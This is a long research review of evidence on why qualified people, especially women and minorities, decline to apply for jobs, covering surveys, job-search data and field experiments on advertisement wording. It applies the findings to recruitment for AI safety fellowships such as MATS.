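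Card and Giuliano (2016), in *Universal screening increases the representation of low-income and minority students*, compared about 40,000 third-graders from the two years before the change with 38,000 from the two years after. The share in gifted programmes rose from 3.3% to 5.5%. After allowing for an existing upward trend, Card and Giuliano attributed 1.5 points of the rise to screening, or about 38 extra children for every 100 the old system would have found. Among the disadvantaged children, who had the lower threshold, the share rose from 1.4% to 4.3%. Screening accounted for 2.5 points of that rise, or about 140 extra children for every 100 the old system would have found.

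Only 8% of the newly identified children were white, compared with 61% of those the old system would have found. They were more likely to be Hispanic (46% against 16%) and less likely to have parents who spoke English (29% against 74%). Card and Giuliano also say that the old system overlooked girls, but the difference they found (56% girls against 45%) is well within its margin of error.

Disadvantaged children found by screening had almost exactly the same average IQ as those found by referral, about 124. One in five of the children found by screening reached 130, the threshold for other children. But their reading and maths scores were about a third of a standard deviation lower than those of the referred children. Teachers and parents seem to have referred children who did well at school and overlooked equally able children with more ordinary results.

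The district cut its budget for IQ tests in 2007 and suspended screening in 2010, under financial pressure from the recession. By 2011 the share of children in gifted programmes had fallen back to its 2004 and 2005 level. Card and Giuliano take this as evidence that screening itself had found the children, since any greater awareness among teachers and parents should have lasted. The smaller budget for IQ tests may also have contributed to the fall.

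The children did not choose whether to be considered, so none of this was self-screening. Part of the gap arose because parents could pay for a private IQ test and skip the queue. The rest came mainly from adults who did not recognise children's ability, especially when the family spoke another language. The nearest equivalent in AI safety is an employer who relies on recommendations from trusted colleagues, as many told Teichman they do. They may miss able people whom nobody in the field knows, however confident those people are. Florida's ratio of 140 per 100 doesn't carry over to adults, who can put themselves forward without waiting for a teacher.

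Finding qualified children did not always get them into the classes. After screening began, 6.4% of disadvantaged third-graders had an IQ score above their threshold, but only 4.3% had gifted status. The final decision also depended on input from parents and teachers and on a checklist of "gifted indicators".

### Women who apply less often and succeed more often

No government tests every adult for every job, so job-search records are a weaker substitute. They show which openings people viewed or applied for, but usually not who was qualified. The best-known figures come from a 2019 LinkedIn report based on data from more than 610 million members, according to The Global Recruiter. The World Economic Forum (2019) reported that women and men viewed about the same number of jobs, but women were 16% less likely to apply for a job they had viewed. The Week's *More women than men are getting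 hired from LinkedIn* adds that women applied for 20% fewer jobs overall and were 16% more likely to be hired when they applied. For more senior jobs, The Week puts women's hiring advantage at 18%, while The Global Recruiter gives 10.2%.

Newer figures from JobLeads, a company that sells job-search services, show a similar drop between looking and applying. According to BenefitsPRO's *Salary transparency cited as critical tool to close 9.5% gender expectation gap* (2026), women clicked on job listings almost as often as men. Among those who clicked on at least one listing, 94% of men and 81% of women applied for a job.

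Stricter self-screening would explain women's higher success rate, but that rate doesn't show whether the applications they held back were worth sending, because dropping the least promising ones raises it either way. On LinkedIn's figures, a woman who sends 80 applications for every 100 a man sends will receive about 93 offers for every 100 he receives. The 20 applications she didn't send would make up the other seven offers if they succeeded only about a third as often as his average application, so they could have been mostly long shots.

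Success rates can also differ when men and women use the same rule for deciding whether to apply. Suppose everyone applies whenever they have at least a 10% chance of success. If women have a 30% chance at half of the jobs they find and a 10% chance at the rest, 20% of their applications succeed. If men have a 30% chance at only a quarter of the jobs they find and a 10% chance at the rest, 15% succeed. Women's success rate is then a third higher, although they are no more cautious than men. Detecting stricter self-screening would require comparing the weakest applications that each group sends, and LinkedIn published only averages.

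Women may also succeed more often because they ask for less money. An analysis of 2.5 million bids on the freelancing site PeoplePerHour found that women proposed lower prices and were more likely to win the work (abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Is There a Gender Wage Gap in Online Labor Markets?*, 2019). Teutloff, Stenzhorn and Kässi (2025) also found that women had a higher success rate on a large freelancing platform, where job preferences and asking wages explained most of the pay gap. In the JobLeads data, women's salary expectations were 9.5% lower than men's. The Behavioural Insights Team, a British consultancy, found in its partner employers' records that women were usually more likely to be hired than men who applied for the same positions (*Gender differences in response to requirements in job adverts*, 2022). It calls stricter self-screening a plausible reason, but it had no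 data on applicants' qualifications.

Danish records give a better view of where people apply. Since 2015, people receiving unemployment insurance there have had to log the jobs they apply for, usually 1.5 to 2 a week, or risk losing benefits. *The Gender Application Gap* (Fluchtmann, Glenny and colleagues, 2023) linked 2.9 million of these applications from 105,879 people to records of their education, previous work and next job. The data show which jobs people choose when they have to apply for something, but not whether women apply for fewer jobs, because the rule largely determines how many applications people log.

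Fluchtmann and colleagues weighted the women in the sample to match the men in education, experience and other characteristics. The women still applied for jobs that typically paid 4.5% less. The share of their applications that went to the lowest-paid tenth of jobs was 8.2 percentage points higher than the men's, and the share that went to the highest-paid tenth was 4.8 points lower. Differences in where men and women applied could account for 72% of the remaining gap in starting wages.

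These records come closest to an estimate of missing qualified people in the case of professional jobs. Women in the weighted sample were less likely than men to end up in these jobs, but Fluchtmann and colleagues calculated that they would have been more likely to if they had applied for the same jobs as men. The calculation assumes that women who don't apply for such jobs would do as well as similar women who do. That could easily be wrong, because the women who apply may have strengths that the records don't show.

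Fluchtmann and colleagues also looked for signs that confidence was the reason. If overconfident men were chasing jobs that were hard to get, they should have taken longer to find work, but if anything they found it slightly faster. If women had started out too pessimistic and then learned better, their applications should have changed over time differently from men's, but they did not. The researchers do not consider this conclusive, because other differences between men and women could hide an effect of confidence.

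They did find evidence of different preferences. Women sent more of their applications to part-time jobs, jobs closer to home and firms where employees take longer parental leave, which tend to pay less. The differences were larger among parents of young children but still substantial among people without children. Lochner and Merkl's *Gender-Specific Application Behavior, Matching, and the Residual Gender Earnings Gap* (2023) similarly found that women in Germany were less likely to apply to high-wage firms that demanded a lot of flexibility, but those who did apply were as likely as men to be hired.

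Some women may be missing from AI safety's applicant pools for the same reason, since fellowships such as MATS require people to spend months in a particular city. A woman who could do the work but can't leave home for three months is a qualified non-applicant, even if she judges her own ability accurately. A part-time or remote place might lead her to apply, but telling her that the bar is lower than she thinks would not.

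## Surveys and hypothetical advertisements: how qualified people think they must be

Job-search records show which openings people pass over, but not how qualified they thought they had to be. According to a popular saying, men apply for a job when they meet 60% of the requirements, and women only when they meet 100%. Sheryl Sandberg repeated it in her book *Lean In*, attributing it to an internal report at Hewlett-Packard.

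In *Anecdata, or how McKinsey's story became Sheryl Sandberg's fact*, Rice (2014) tried to find that report. Sandberg had taken the claim from an article in a magazine published by the consultancy McKinsey, which mentioned research at HP but gave no reference. The article's first author told Rice that the claim came from confidential interviews with senior executives at several companies, and that McKinsey's team could not supply the HP document. HP could not help either. *The Confidence Code*, another book that repeats the figures, cites an article about HP's supply chains, which Rice found irrelevant. Rice suspects that an executive was describing how hard it was to get women to apply for senior posts, and used the percentages as a figure of speech. The Behavioural Insights Team also thinks the source was probably an executive's speculative comment. A study may exist, but nobody has produced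 its sample, questions or data.

### What people say they need

For *Why Women Don't Apply for Jobs Unless They're 100% Qualified*, Mohr (2014) asked over 1,000 people, mostly American professionals, why they had decided not to apply for a job when they didn't meet all the qualifications. These were their main reasons.

| Main reason for not applying | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| They wouldn't hire me, and I didn't want to waste time and energy | 41% | 46% |
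| They wouldn't hire me, and I didn't want to risk failing | 22% | 13% |
| I was following the guidelines about who should apply | 15% | 8% |
| I didn't think I could do the job well | 10% | 12% |

Most of these people said they did not apply because their chance of success was low, and few doubted that they could do the work. Mohr concludes that they misunderstood the hiring process, not their own abilities, and that they need better information about it more than they need confidence. But Mohr could not check whether they were wrong to expect rejection. Salwender and Stahlberg (2024), in *Do women only apply when they are 100% qualified*, also doubt that people can or will report a lack of confidence accurately. Because Mohr asked only about jobs for which people fell short on paper, the survey excludes anyone who met every requirement and still did not apply.

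Lee (2018), in *How prepared do I have to be for a job?*, asked people what percentage of the necessary skills and knowledge they would want to have before applying. Across five studies, women answered 79% on average and men 72%. Another researcher later failed to reproduce the difference, but Salwender and Stahlberg found a smaller one among German students, with women answering 76% and men 73%. They then pooled 11 comparisons from this work and their own further studies, and found a difference of 0.31 standard deviations, with a plausible range from 0.20 to 0.42. At that size, a randomly chosen woman would name a higher figure than a randomly chosen man about 59% of the time.

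Men and women therefore both say they want to meet roughly three-quarters of the requirements, which may matter more to a recruiter than the difference of a few points between them. Salwender and Stahlberg cite a recruiting company's analysis in which the chance of an interview did not rise between a 50% match and a 100% match. If that held generally, people who meet half the requirements but wait until they meet 75% would be passing up jobs for which they had as good a chance of an interview as anyone. However, people who apply with half the listed qualifications may have strengths that the list leaves out, so someone without such strengths could easily do worse.

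Lee also found that women set the higher figure only for themselves, and that the gender difference disappeared when people judged how prepared somebody else should be. But Coffman and colleagues found that women set a higher standard for any applicant. The studies asked different questions, and a person can think a friend should take a chance on a job while still believing that the employer's standard is high. If Lee's result is the better guide, publishing the standard may not be enough, because some women would still hold themselves to a stricter one. In Lee's last study, the gender difference disappeared when the job description presented the company as valuing learning.

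### The Behavioural Insights Team's experiment

Asking people for a percentage makes them think about percentages, which they may never do when they read a job advertisement. The Behavioural Insights Team instead showed people an advertisement, asked whether they would apply, and then measured their qualifications. It recruited 11,172 adults who had recently looked for work or expected to within two years. It dropped 704 whose claimed experience implied they had started full-time work before age 13, leaving 10,468.

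The advertised job was in no particular industry and called for leadership, communication, problem-solving, time management and teamwork. Each participant saw one of three wordings. The "specific" version asked, among other things, for people who had managed a team of at least two. The "high-level" version asked for "good leadership skills", and the "masculine" version for a "natural leader". Participants rated from 1 to 7 how likely they were to apply. They then answered 70 questions, 14 for each skill, about how often they had done various things at work, from writing emails to giving a media interview. Their score was the share they had done more than rarely. Men's and women's scores did not differ.

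If *s* is that share, the team's model gives the difference between men's and women's willingness to apply, on the seven-point scale, as

men − women = 0.265 − 0.373*s*

The gap is about 0.25 points for people with none of the experiences, 0.08 points for people with half of them, and zero for people with 71% of them. Splitting the sample at its median score gives a simpler comparison. In the less qualified half, men were 4.3 percentage points more likely than women to answer 5 or higher. In the more qualified half, the difference was 0.1 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 2.5.

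The team's best-known result is that men apply when they meet 52.1% of the qualifications and women when they meet 55.7%. These figures are the average scores of the men and women who answered 6 or 7, not thresholds, so a man who scored 20% and said he was likely to apply lowered the men's figure. If everyone had said yes regardless of experience, each figure would have been the average score for that sex, even though nobody needed that score to apply. The scores were also based on a list of 70 experiences, not on the five requirements in the advertisement. Someone who had done half the things on the list might have met all five requirements, since a person can be an excellent communicator without ever having spoken on television. The small gap between men and women is good evidence against a difference as large as that between 60% and 100%, but the new figures should not replace the old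 ones as a rule about when people apply.

The results don't support the idea that well-qualified women hold back more than equally qualified men. Among people with less experience, men were keener to apply than women. An employer whose potential applicants behaved this way would miss few of the best women and would receive some extra applications from weaker male candidates. The Behavioural Insights Team argues that the difference still matters, because men who apply for jobs slightly beyond their qualifications may be promoted sooner.

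But "more qualified" here meant being in the upper half of a general sample of workers on skills that almost every job requires. A research fellowship selects from a much narrower group, in a technical field that many people associate with men. Coffman and colleagues report in *Whether to Apply* that qualified women applied less than qualified men for more challenging work in such fields, including on the freelancing site Upwork. Equal willingness among well-qualified men and women also doesn't show how many of them hold back. Nearly a third of all participants answered 4 or lower, and some of them may have been suitable but thought they were not.

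The team wanted to test whether clearer requirements would narrow the gap, but couldn't because participants did not find the specific version any clearer than the others. They also rated themselves a worse match for it. In the model, women's willingness to apply is 0.23 points lower with the specific wording than with the high-level wording, and men's is about 0.08 points lower, though the larger drop for women could be due to chance. The team blames the longer text and the vagueness of a job that belonged to no industry. Another possibility is that almost anyone can claim good leadership skills, but people who have never managed a team know they don't meet a requirement to have done so. Specific requirements may therefore put people off even if they are more honest.

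Among less qualified participants, men rated their overall match with the job higher than women did, but when participants rated themselves on each requirement separately, women's ratings were slightly higher than men's. The team suggests prompting people to go through the requirements one at a time before deciding whether to apply. It has not shown that this would change anyone's decision, and it estimates that the difference in overall self-ratings accounted for only 0.018 points of willingness to apply on the seven-point scale.

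### Six criteria out of ten

Salwender and Stahlberg tested the saying more literally. In their first study, 289 German students read an advertisement for a place to write a thesis at a media design company, which listed ten criteria. Half the students were asked to imagine that their CV met all ten, and half that it met six. Both men and women were much keener to apply when the CV met all ten, and the difference between the two CVs explained about 22% of the variation in their answers. This effect did not differ significantly by gender (p = 0.91), and a statistical comparison favoured no gender difference over some difference by nearly five to one.

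About 76% of these students were women, so only about 35 men saw each version of the CV. The comparison between the sexes has a margin of error of roughly half a point on a seven-point scale. That is precise enough to rule out a pattern in which men apply when they meet six criteria and women do not, but not to rule out a difference as small as the one the Behavioural Insights Team found. Two repeats of the experiment, combined with the first, also showed no gap at 60%.

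People may judge an invented CV as if they were advising a friend, so the next three studies used participants' own qualifications. Samples of 213, 316 and 278 people, the last including people already in work, said whether they would apply for a job and then ticked which of its ten criteria they met. In the combined data, the correlation between the share of criteria met and the intention to apply was 0.30 for women and 0.08 for men. This suggests that women paid more attention to the requirements, but it does not clearly support the saying, because the difference came mainly from people who met 70% or more of the criteria. In that group, men were less willing to apply than women. Among people who met fewer criteria, women were not clearly less willing than men.

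Even this pattern is doubtful. It was statistically significant in the combined data (p = 0.038) but not consistently in the separate studies, and a second analysis found almost exactly equal support for a difference and for no difference. The order of the questions may also have contributed. People who have just said they would apply have a reason to tick boxes they are unsure about. If women did this more than men, the correlation would be stronger for women even if both decided whether to apply in the same way.

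Women in these studies did report more fear of a bad reaction from recruiters, a stronger habit of following rules, and lower self-esteem. Salwender and Stahlberg suggest that women find it psychologically harder to apply but overcome the difficulty. Another explanation is that applying isn't psychologically difficult when the application is imaginary.

### When applying costs nothing

Applying to a hypothetical advertisement takes no effort and can't end in rejection, so under the earlier break-even rule, anyone who would like the job should say yes, however poor their chances. Willingness then depends mostly on whether the job sounds attractive. In the Behavioural Insights Team's model, going from none of the 70 experiences to all of them raises women's willingness by only about 1.1 points out of a possible six, and men's by 0.7. Real applicants who had to spend an evening on a form and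 might be rejected would probably take more account of their qualifications.

What people say they would do can even be the opposite of what they do. The women in Salwender and Stahlberg's studies were more willing to apply than the men, whereas in the LinkedIn figures that the World Economic Forum reported, women applied less readily than men. The jobs were different, and students may have wanted to please the researchers, but a programme that used such a survey to forecast its applicants could be badly wrong. Hypothetical studies are better suited to comparing how people read two versions of a text and to finding out how qualified they think they must be.

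In *It's Not About the Money*, Scholz (2026) had 901 people, most of them students, compete and pay for a real role as leader of a group of three. Each group member received €3.50 and could put any part of it into a common pot. Every euro in the pot returned 50 cents to each member, so the group earned the most if everyone contributed everything, but each person earned the most by keeping their own money. The leader had three minutes to persuade the other two in private chats.

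After a first round with randomly chosen leaders, people bid to lead the next round. The highest bidder got the role and paid the second-highest bid. Under this rule, people do best to bid exactly what the role is worth to them, because a lower bid does not reduce the price and may lose them the role. Everyone bid for two versions of the role, one with a salary of €0.35 and one with a salary of €1.75.

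For the low salary, women bid €0.41 on average and men €0.39. For the high salary, women bid €1.11 and men €1.25, an 11% difference that was very unlikely to be due to chance. Yet groups led by women contributed as much as groups led by men. Women were at least as confident as men that they could persuade their team, so self-doubt does not explain the gap, and neither do attitudes to risk. Telling these women that they would make good leaders would probably have changed little.

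Scholz thinks stereotypes are the explanation. Participants rated whom each role suited on a scale from −1 (women) to 1 (men), and the average was −0.016 for the low-paid version and 0.044 for the high-paid one. Men who thought the high-paid role suited men better also bid more for it, which suggests that the salary made men keener rather than putting women off. But the shift is tiny, and 64% of participants thought both versions suited men and women equally. Scholz also randomly assigned some participants to lead a group in the first round, but this experience did not close the gap.

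The bids also provide evidence about people of both sexes who hold back. The average bid for the high-paid role was €1.18, though the salary alone was worth €1.75. Someone who bid €1.18 lost to a rival who bid €1.50, but could have won the role and come out 25 cents ahead by bidding €1.75. Scholz takes the low bids as a sign that people saw leading as a burden. This is one of the few studies to measure that part of the application decision in money, though the stakes were far smaller than a career.

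### Requirements that touch a stereotype

Some requirements may discourage people because they expect the employer to think badly of their group. *When Job Ads Turn You Down* (Wille and Derous, 2017) studied this with final-year master's students in Belgium. Women in a pilot study had said that men regard women as emotional, and that they disliked this. In the first study, 218 women read advertisements asking for either calm or extraverted people. Those who read the advertisements for calm people found the job less attractive (3.39 against 3.62 on a five-point scale), a modest difference that was only just significant (p = 0.04).

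In the second study, 105 women and 78 men chose between two advertisements for the same job. One described calmness with an adjective ("You are calm/not nervous") and the other described it as behaviour ("You remain calm in stressful situations"). Wille and Derous counted people as qualified if they scored in the calmer half on a personality questionnaire. Of the women who chose the adjective version, 31% were qualified, compared with 41% of those who chose the behaviour version. For men, the figures were 78% and 76%.

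Wille and Derous conclude that the adjective put qualified women off, but their evidence is weaker than it looks. Their "application rate" is the share of applicants who were qualified, not the share of qualified people who applied. The large gap between women and men arises mostly because fewer women passed the questionnaire's cut-off, which is unrelated to applying. Everyone had to choose one of the two advertisements, so nobody could decline to apply. If about half the women chose each one, chance could explain the difference between 31% and 41%. Wille and Derous report much the same results using all qualified people as the base, but they give no figures.

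In *Getting the Words Right* (2017), Wille and Derous report that the wording of requirements also affects whether job seekers from ethnic minorities decide to apply. *Help Really Wanted?* describes an experiment with real advertisements for administrative assistants, shop staff and security guards. The researchers randomly added phrases related to age stereotypes and found that this language discouraged older applicants. The finding could be relevant to AI safety organisations that want experienced people from other fields, though the jobs in the experiment have little in common with research or policy.

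The Behavioural Insights Team's data might show whether social class matters. The team recorded household income, ethnicity, age and disability but published separate results only for men and women. With more than 10,000 participants, it could check whether people from poorer households want more experience before they apply, as Goodman's results for college entrance tests might suggest. The data would be less useful for studying career changers, because the hypothetical job belonged to no industry and so did not require anyone to change career.

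### Do abler people set themselves a higher bar?

The hypothetical studies give little sign that the most capable people also have the strictest standards. If they did, a programme could lose its best candidates first. In the Behavioural Insights Team's model, women's willingness to apply keeps rising with experience, while men's willingness levels off and begins to dip slightly at about 83% of the listed experiences. Salwender and Stahlberg also found hints that highly qualified men hold back.

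These men may have thought the job was beneath them. Salwender and Stahlberg suggest that they wanted more of a challenge or expected employers to see them as overqualified. They cite research in which hiring managers took a less favourable view of very capable candidates, partly because the managers expected them to leave. An experiment at Uber, described in *Words Matter*, is consistent with this. Removing optional qualifications from advertisements drew in less skilled women but lost some highly skilled ones. Announcing that the bar is low could discourage such people from applying.

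A direct test would compare the match that people demand of themselves with the qualifications they have. Salwender and Stahlberg asked a total of 529 students for both in their second and third studies, and have made the data public. Their article does not report how the two are related, but anyone could work it out from the data.

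## Field experiments on what the advertisement says

An employer can rewrite an advertisement in an afternoon, and economists have tested several ways of doing so on people deciding whether to apply for real jobs. Some researchers stated the required qualifications more precisely or shortened the list of requirements, while others added encouragement or facts about the selection process.

A change of wording helps a programme only if the extra applicants it attracts include people above the bar. Otherwise, it only gives reviewers more forms to read. An employer who posts two versions of an advertisement can't work out the application rate for each, because nobody knows how many people read it and did not apply. Most of the researchers below therefore identified the readers before those readers decided whether to apply.

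### Saying where the bar is

In late 2017, Coffman and colleagues acted as an employer on the freelancing site Upwork. At the time, freelancers could take skills tests on the site and display their scores on their profiles. The researchers wrote to 1,083 Americans who displayed a score in management or analytical skills and invited each to apply for only one of two one-hour writing jobs, an intermediate one for $70 or an expert one for $150.

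All the freelancers read that the expert job called for management expertise or experience in analytical thinking, which they could show through education, past work and test scores. A third of them read nothing more about the requirements. Another third also read that the employer expected most successful applicants to have a test score above 3.75 out of 5 for management or 4.05 for analytical skills. The rest read an invitation to apply for the expert job if they had such a score. Just under a quarter of the freelancers did, and the researchers counted these 256 people as qualified.

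The World Economic Forum's *Why clear job descriptions matter for gender equality* (2024) reports that 6% of qualified women and 22% of qualified men applied for the expert job when the wording was vague. With the invitation, 29% of qualified women applied. Qualified women's application rate was about 10 percentage points higher with the milder statement about successful applicants, after adjusting for differences between the freelancers' profiles, but this could easily be chance. Between 19% and 23% of qualified men applied, whichever version they read.

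Only about 33 qualified women read each version, so the 6% is two women and the 29% is about ten. Chance would rarely produce a difference that large, but two or three more applications under the vague wording would have made the result much less striking. Coffman and colleagues registered the experiment in 2020, three years after running it, so there is no public record of which comparisons they had planned.

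The researchers thought a personal message might itself persuade people that they were qualified, so they offered two jobs, which meant everyone still had to decide whether to try for the harder one. But this design makes it harder to generalize the result to people who don't apply at all. About a fifth of the freelancers applied for one job or the other, whichever version they read. The stated score may therefore have moved qualified women from the intermediate job to the expert one without bringing in anyone who would have stayed away. In AI safety, the equivalent would be a researcher who applies for a junior post when they could have had a senior one.

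An experiment on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, was less encouraging. Coffman and colleagues had 1,502 people solve problems and then say how large a bonus they would need before applying for a better-paid second round. Half learned that most employers wanted a first-round score above 10. This raised qualified women's estimate of their chances by about 3 percentage points and lowered qualified men's by about 2, which closed the gap between them, but it had no detectable effect on the bonus people asked for. Some participants may have been reluctant for a reason that knowing the bar would not change, since 29% of men and 25% of women said they would never choose to let someone else's decision affect their pay.

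The published version of the paper, *Whether to Apply*, adds a repeat of the Upwork experiment, run in late 2021 with 2,243 people on Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. This time the researchers registered their plan first. Participants took a test of science, mathematics and mechanical comprehension drawn from the American armed forces' aptitude exam, built a CV that included their score, and chose between a basic job and an expert one. When the advertisement was vague, 42% of qualified women and 56% of qualified men applied for the expert job. When it stated a score, up to 62% of women did, according to the World Economic Forum. Each group had at least 142 people, so a rise of 20 percentage points is well beyond chance, though the 62% comes from the more successful of the two clearer versions.

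Qualified men on Prolific also applied more often when they knew the required score, which is probably why Coffman and colleagues were more cautious in the published paper than in their 2021 draft. There they wrote that clearer qualifications narrow the gap between qualified men and women, and make the applicant pool both more diverse and more talented. In the abstract of *Whether to Apply*, they conclude that clearer qualifications lead more qualified women to apply, and they call the effects on men "mixed". The men's response helps an employer who wants more qualified applicants of either sex, even if it keeps the gap from closing.

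Unlike most people considering an AI safety fellowship, the Upwork freelancers already knew their own scores. Of the two beliefs behind P, the test had informed their belief about their ability, and the advertisement then corrected their belief about the bar. A fellowship could publish the typical coding scores of people it has admitted, much as MIT publishes the middle range of its students' entrance test scores. But this would ask people to screen themselves on coding scores, and MATS found almost no relation between its fellows' coding scores and their mentors' ratings. Coffman and colleagues similarly say that a stated bar improves the pool only if people who clear it are not systematically worse in other ways.

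They argue that employers can also be more specific where no single score exists. Their example is the University of Houston, whose criteria for a tenured post include a book accepted by a reputable press and at least four articles or book chapters. This is plausible but untested. Both successful experiments used a test score, and the Behavioural Insights Team could not test clearer wording because its participants did not find the specific version any clearer.

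### Cutting the list of requirements

In *Words Matter*, Abraham, Hallermeier and Stein tested shorter lists of requirements in Uber's job advertisements. *Job Credentials In the Labor Market* (Abraham, 2018) set out the planned changes, which were to delete optional qualifications such as "PhD preferred", drop adjectives such as the "excellent" in "excellent coding skills", and rewrite vague criteria such as "think like your enemy". For four months from August 2018, about 60,000 people who came directly to Uber's careers website saw either the original or the rewritten advertisements, which covered more than 600 corporate jobs.

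The rewritten advertisements drew 7% more applications, with similar increases among men and women. The additional men came from all skill levels, including the highest. Among women, however, *Words Matter* reports that the new wording attracted less skilled applicants and lost some highly skilled ones. An employer who counted only the number of women applying would have missed this loss.

Coffman and colleagues describe an earlier version of the study, from 2020, in which the women who answered Uber's original advertisements were significantly more skilled than the men. That pattern would appear if women screened themselves more strictly than men did. It did not appear in MATS's records. At Uber, the difference in skill disappeared under the softer wording, but if that was partly because some of the best women stayed away, Uber did not benefit from that part of the change.

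It isn't clear why the changes would put off highly skilled women. Removing "PhD preferred" may give a woman with a PhD one less reason to think she will stand out. This would fit the Upwork result, where women with high scores responded to an employer who asked for high scores, but it doesn't explain why highly skilled men didn't leave too. The Uber team also made three kinds of change at once, so any of them could have caused the effect.

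The people in this experiment had all gone to Uber's website, so they were probably already interested in working there. Someone who had long since decided that Uber would never hire them would not have seen the shorter list. The 7% may therefore not include the people with the most self-doubt, whom a programme would have to reach some other way.

Changing the tone of an advertisement may do less than changing its requirements. Several technology companies sell software meant to remove bias from job advertisements and attract a more diverse set of candidates. According to Lab Manager, Emilio Castilla of MIT and Hye Jin Rho of Michigan State University found that the language of job postings had no practically meaningful effect on how women and men behaved during recruitment.

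### Asking people to apply anyway

MATS, GovAI and Anthropic all ask people not to rule themselves out. Sentences like these are easy to add and would be easy to test, but there is little evidence about whether they work.

The Russell Sage Foundation's *Meeting Every Qualification* describes an experiment designed by Tanner Eastmond, Richard Patterson and Amanda Bonheur. They set up a non-profit firm, the Job Connections Project, which reposts real job advertisements and collects information from interested people. They plan to vary two messages at random. One encourages people to apply even if they do not meet every listed qualification. The other tells them that companies routinely hire people who lack some of the qualifications. The researchers do not appear to have published any results.

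Comparing the two messages would be useful because they address different reasons for not applying. Most people in Mohr's survey thought the employer wouldn't hire them, and learning that employers often hire people like them could raise their estimate of P. A smaller group said they were following the guidelines about who should apply, and an explicit invitation might be enough for them. Anthropic's sentence is closer to an invitation, so it may do little for the larger group if Mohr's respondents are typical.

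The nearest thing to a completed test comes from a large American financial company. In *Signals from On High and the Power of Growth Mindset*, Flory, Leibbrandt and colleagues (2021) studied 5,364 visitors to the company's recruitment page, nearly all interested in either a permanent analyst job or a summer internship. Each visitor saw one of nine statements at the top of the page. One statement encouraged people to apply even if they were unsure that they were a strong fit, because they could learn many of the skills on the job.

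Among students interested in the internship, 73.5% of white students and 64.4% of ethnic minority students applied after seeing the company's usual text, a gap of about 9 percentage points. The encouraging statement shifted the gap by 12 points in minority students' favor, making them slightly more likely to apply than white students. It raised minority women's chance of applying by almost 22%. Flory and colleagues had expected people early in their careers to respond more, because they have less experience of employers who treat ability as fixed.

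The result is promising because many people who consider AI safety fellowships are also students. But besides encouraging readers to apply, the company told them it would teach the skills, which gave them a reason to think the bar was lower. Simply asking people to apply anyway doesn't give them that reason. The researchers also compared eight new statements with the usual one, in two groups of job seekers and for several kinds of people within each, so a few statements could look effective by chance.

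### Encouraging a particular group

Many American employers promise in job advertisements to consider all qualified applicants regardless of sex, colour, age and other protected characteristics. Leibbrandt and List (2018), in *Do Equal Employment Opportunity Statements Backfire?*, tested the effect of this promise by advertising real jobs for administrative assistants in ten American cities. They sent a job description and ten interview questions to everyone who expressed interest, and included the promise in a random half of the descriptions. They had asked for CVs at the start, so they knew the education even of people who went no further. They identified most people's race from social media.

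Leibbrandt and List counted people as qualified if they had finished high school. Among qualified people, 48.5% of those who had not read the promise applied, compared with 43.6% of those who had. The effect was clearest among qualified non-white job seekers, who were 6.4 percentage points less likely to apply if they had read the promise. Non-white job seekers who had not finished high school were 5.7 points more likely to apply if they had read it, though this could be chance. The promise had no clear effect on white job seekers.

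The results depended heavily on the city. In five cities with white majorities, 46.9% of non-white job seekers applied without the promise and 34.4% with it. In five cities that were more racially mixed, the figures were 38.5% and 41.9%, a difference that could be due to chance. The white-majority group includes Los Angeles and Houston, where the census counts many Hispanic people as white. But Leibbrandt and List found similar patterns when they grouped the cities by the race of the job seekers in the experiment.

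More than a year later, Leibbrandt and List surveyed job seekers in four of the cities to find out why the promise might put people off. Respondents thought it made discrimination less likely. But 69% in white-majority cities thought it was a sign that the employer would hire black and Hispanic people as tokens, compared with 29% in mixed cities. Leibbrandt and List conclude that people stayed away because they did not want to be token hires. This fits the difference between the cities, but respondents gave their impressions of an advertisement, not their reasons for applying or not applying. The two surveys were also small, with 175 and 87 usable responses.

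Flory and colleagues had more success with another of their nine texts, a quotation in which the company's chief executive described diversity as a key part of its culture. Among ethnic minority job seekers interested in the permanent job, 74.8% applied after seeing the quotation, compared with 61.3% after seeing the usual text. White job seekers' applications did not change by more than chance could explain. The quotation had no clear effect on students interested in the internship, perhaps because they had less experience of how much a chief executive can influence a company.

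The chief executive's name seems to have mattered more than the words. A third group saw the same text without the name, and only 53.0% of minority job seekers in that group applied. The increase is about a fifth compared with the usual text and about two-fifths compared with the unsigned version, which is why Flory and colleagues describe it as 21–40%. The unsigned version did worse than the usual text, as Leibbrandt and List's results would suggest, though the drop from 61.3% to 53.0% could be chance. Job seekers may treat an unsigned statement about diversity as a formality and a signed one as a commitment.

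Nobody knows whether the people the quotation attracted were good enough for the job. The company received 1,459 applications for the analyst job across all nine versions and made 11 offers. With so few offers, even a large rise in the number of strong minority applicants might not have visibly changed hiring.

In Malawi, Fleischman and Saxena tested job advertisements directed at women and found that encouragement can make selection worse. The women who responded were as skilled by objective measures as other female applicants, but they presented themselves differently, and fewer women got the job. The cues employers used to judge women's skill became less reliable, so less qualified women got through the screening and crowded out better candidates. A fellowship that encourages hesitant people to apply could make the same mistake if it judges applicants by how they describe themselves on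 a form.

An example of someone who succeeded may encourage people more effectively. Coffman and colleagues mention an experiment by Del Carpio and Guadalupe (2018) in which women were more likely to opt into a technology training programme after learning about a woman who had done well. As with the chief executive's quotation, the higher application rate doesn't show how capable the additional applicants were.

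### Facts about the competition

People who expect better candidates to apply might decide differently if they knew more about the competition. *The More You Know* (Gee, 2018) reports a large field experiment in which job seekers could see how many other people had applied. According to Coffman and colleagues, this increased applications, more among women than men. They suggest that the number reduced uncertainty.

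Showing people how many others have applied makes them more willing to apply, possibly for two reasons. Someone who imagines hundreds of applicants might be relieved to see 30, and someone who sees several hundred may conclude that the job is worth having. The first effect would help SPAR fill a project that had only five applications, but it would not help MATS, which would have to show a number above 2,000. People who worry about displacing someone better need to know how good the other applicants are, and they can't learn that from the number of applicants.

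How people expect to be judged may also affect whether they apply. Coffman and colleagues cite field experiments in which competitive pay schemes deterred women more than men. *Discrimination, Rejection, and Willingness to Apply* (Boring, Coffman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people are more willing to apply when the employer can't see their gender or age. The study used a simulated job market on Prolific, not a field experiment, but participants' choices affected what they earned.

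In the simulation, 2,488 candidates took a ten-question test of coding skills. They then chose repeatedly between a sure payment and an application that paid $1 if a recruiter hired them. The sure payment rose from 5 cents to $1.25, and the highest amount a candidate turned down measured their willingness to apply. Every candidate made these choices for two versions of their CV, one showing their gender and age and one hiding them. The recruiters were other participants, who earned more if the people they hired had done well on the test.

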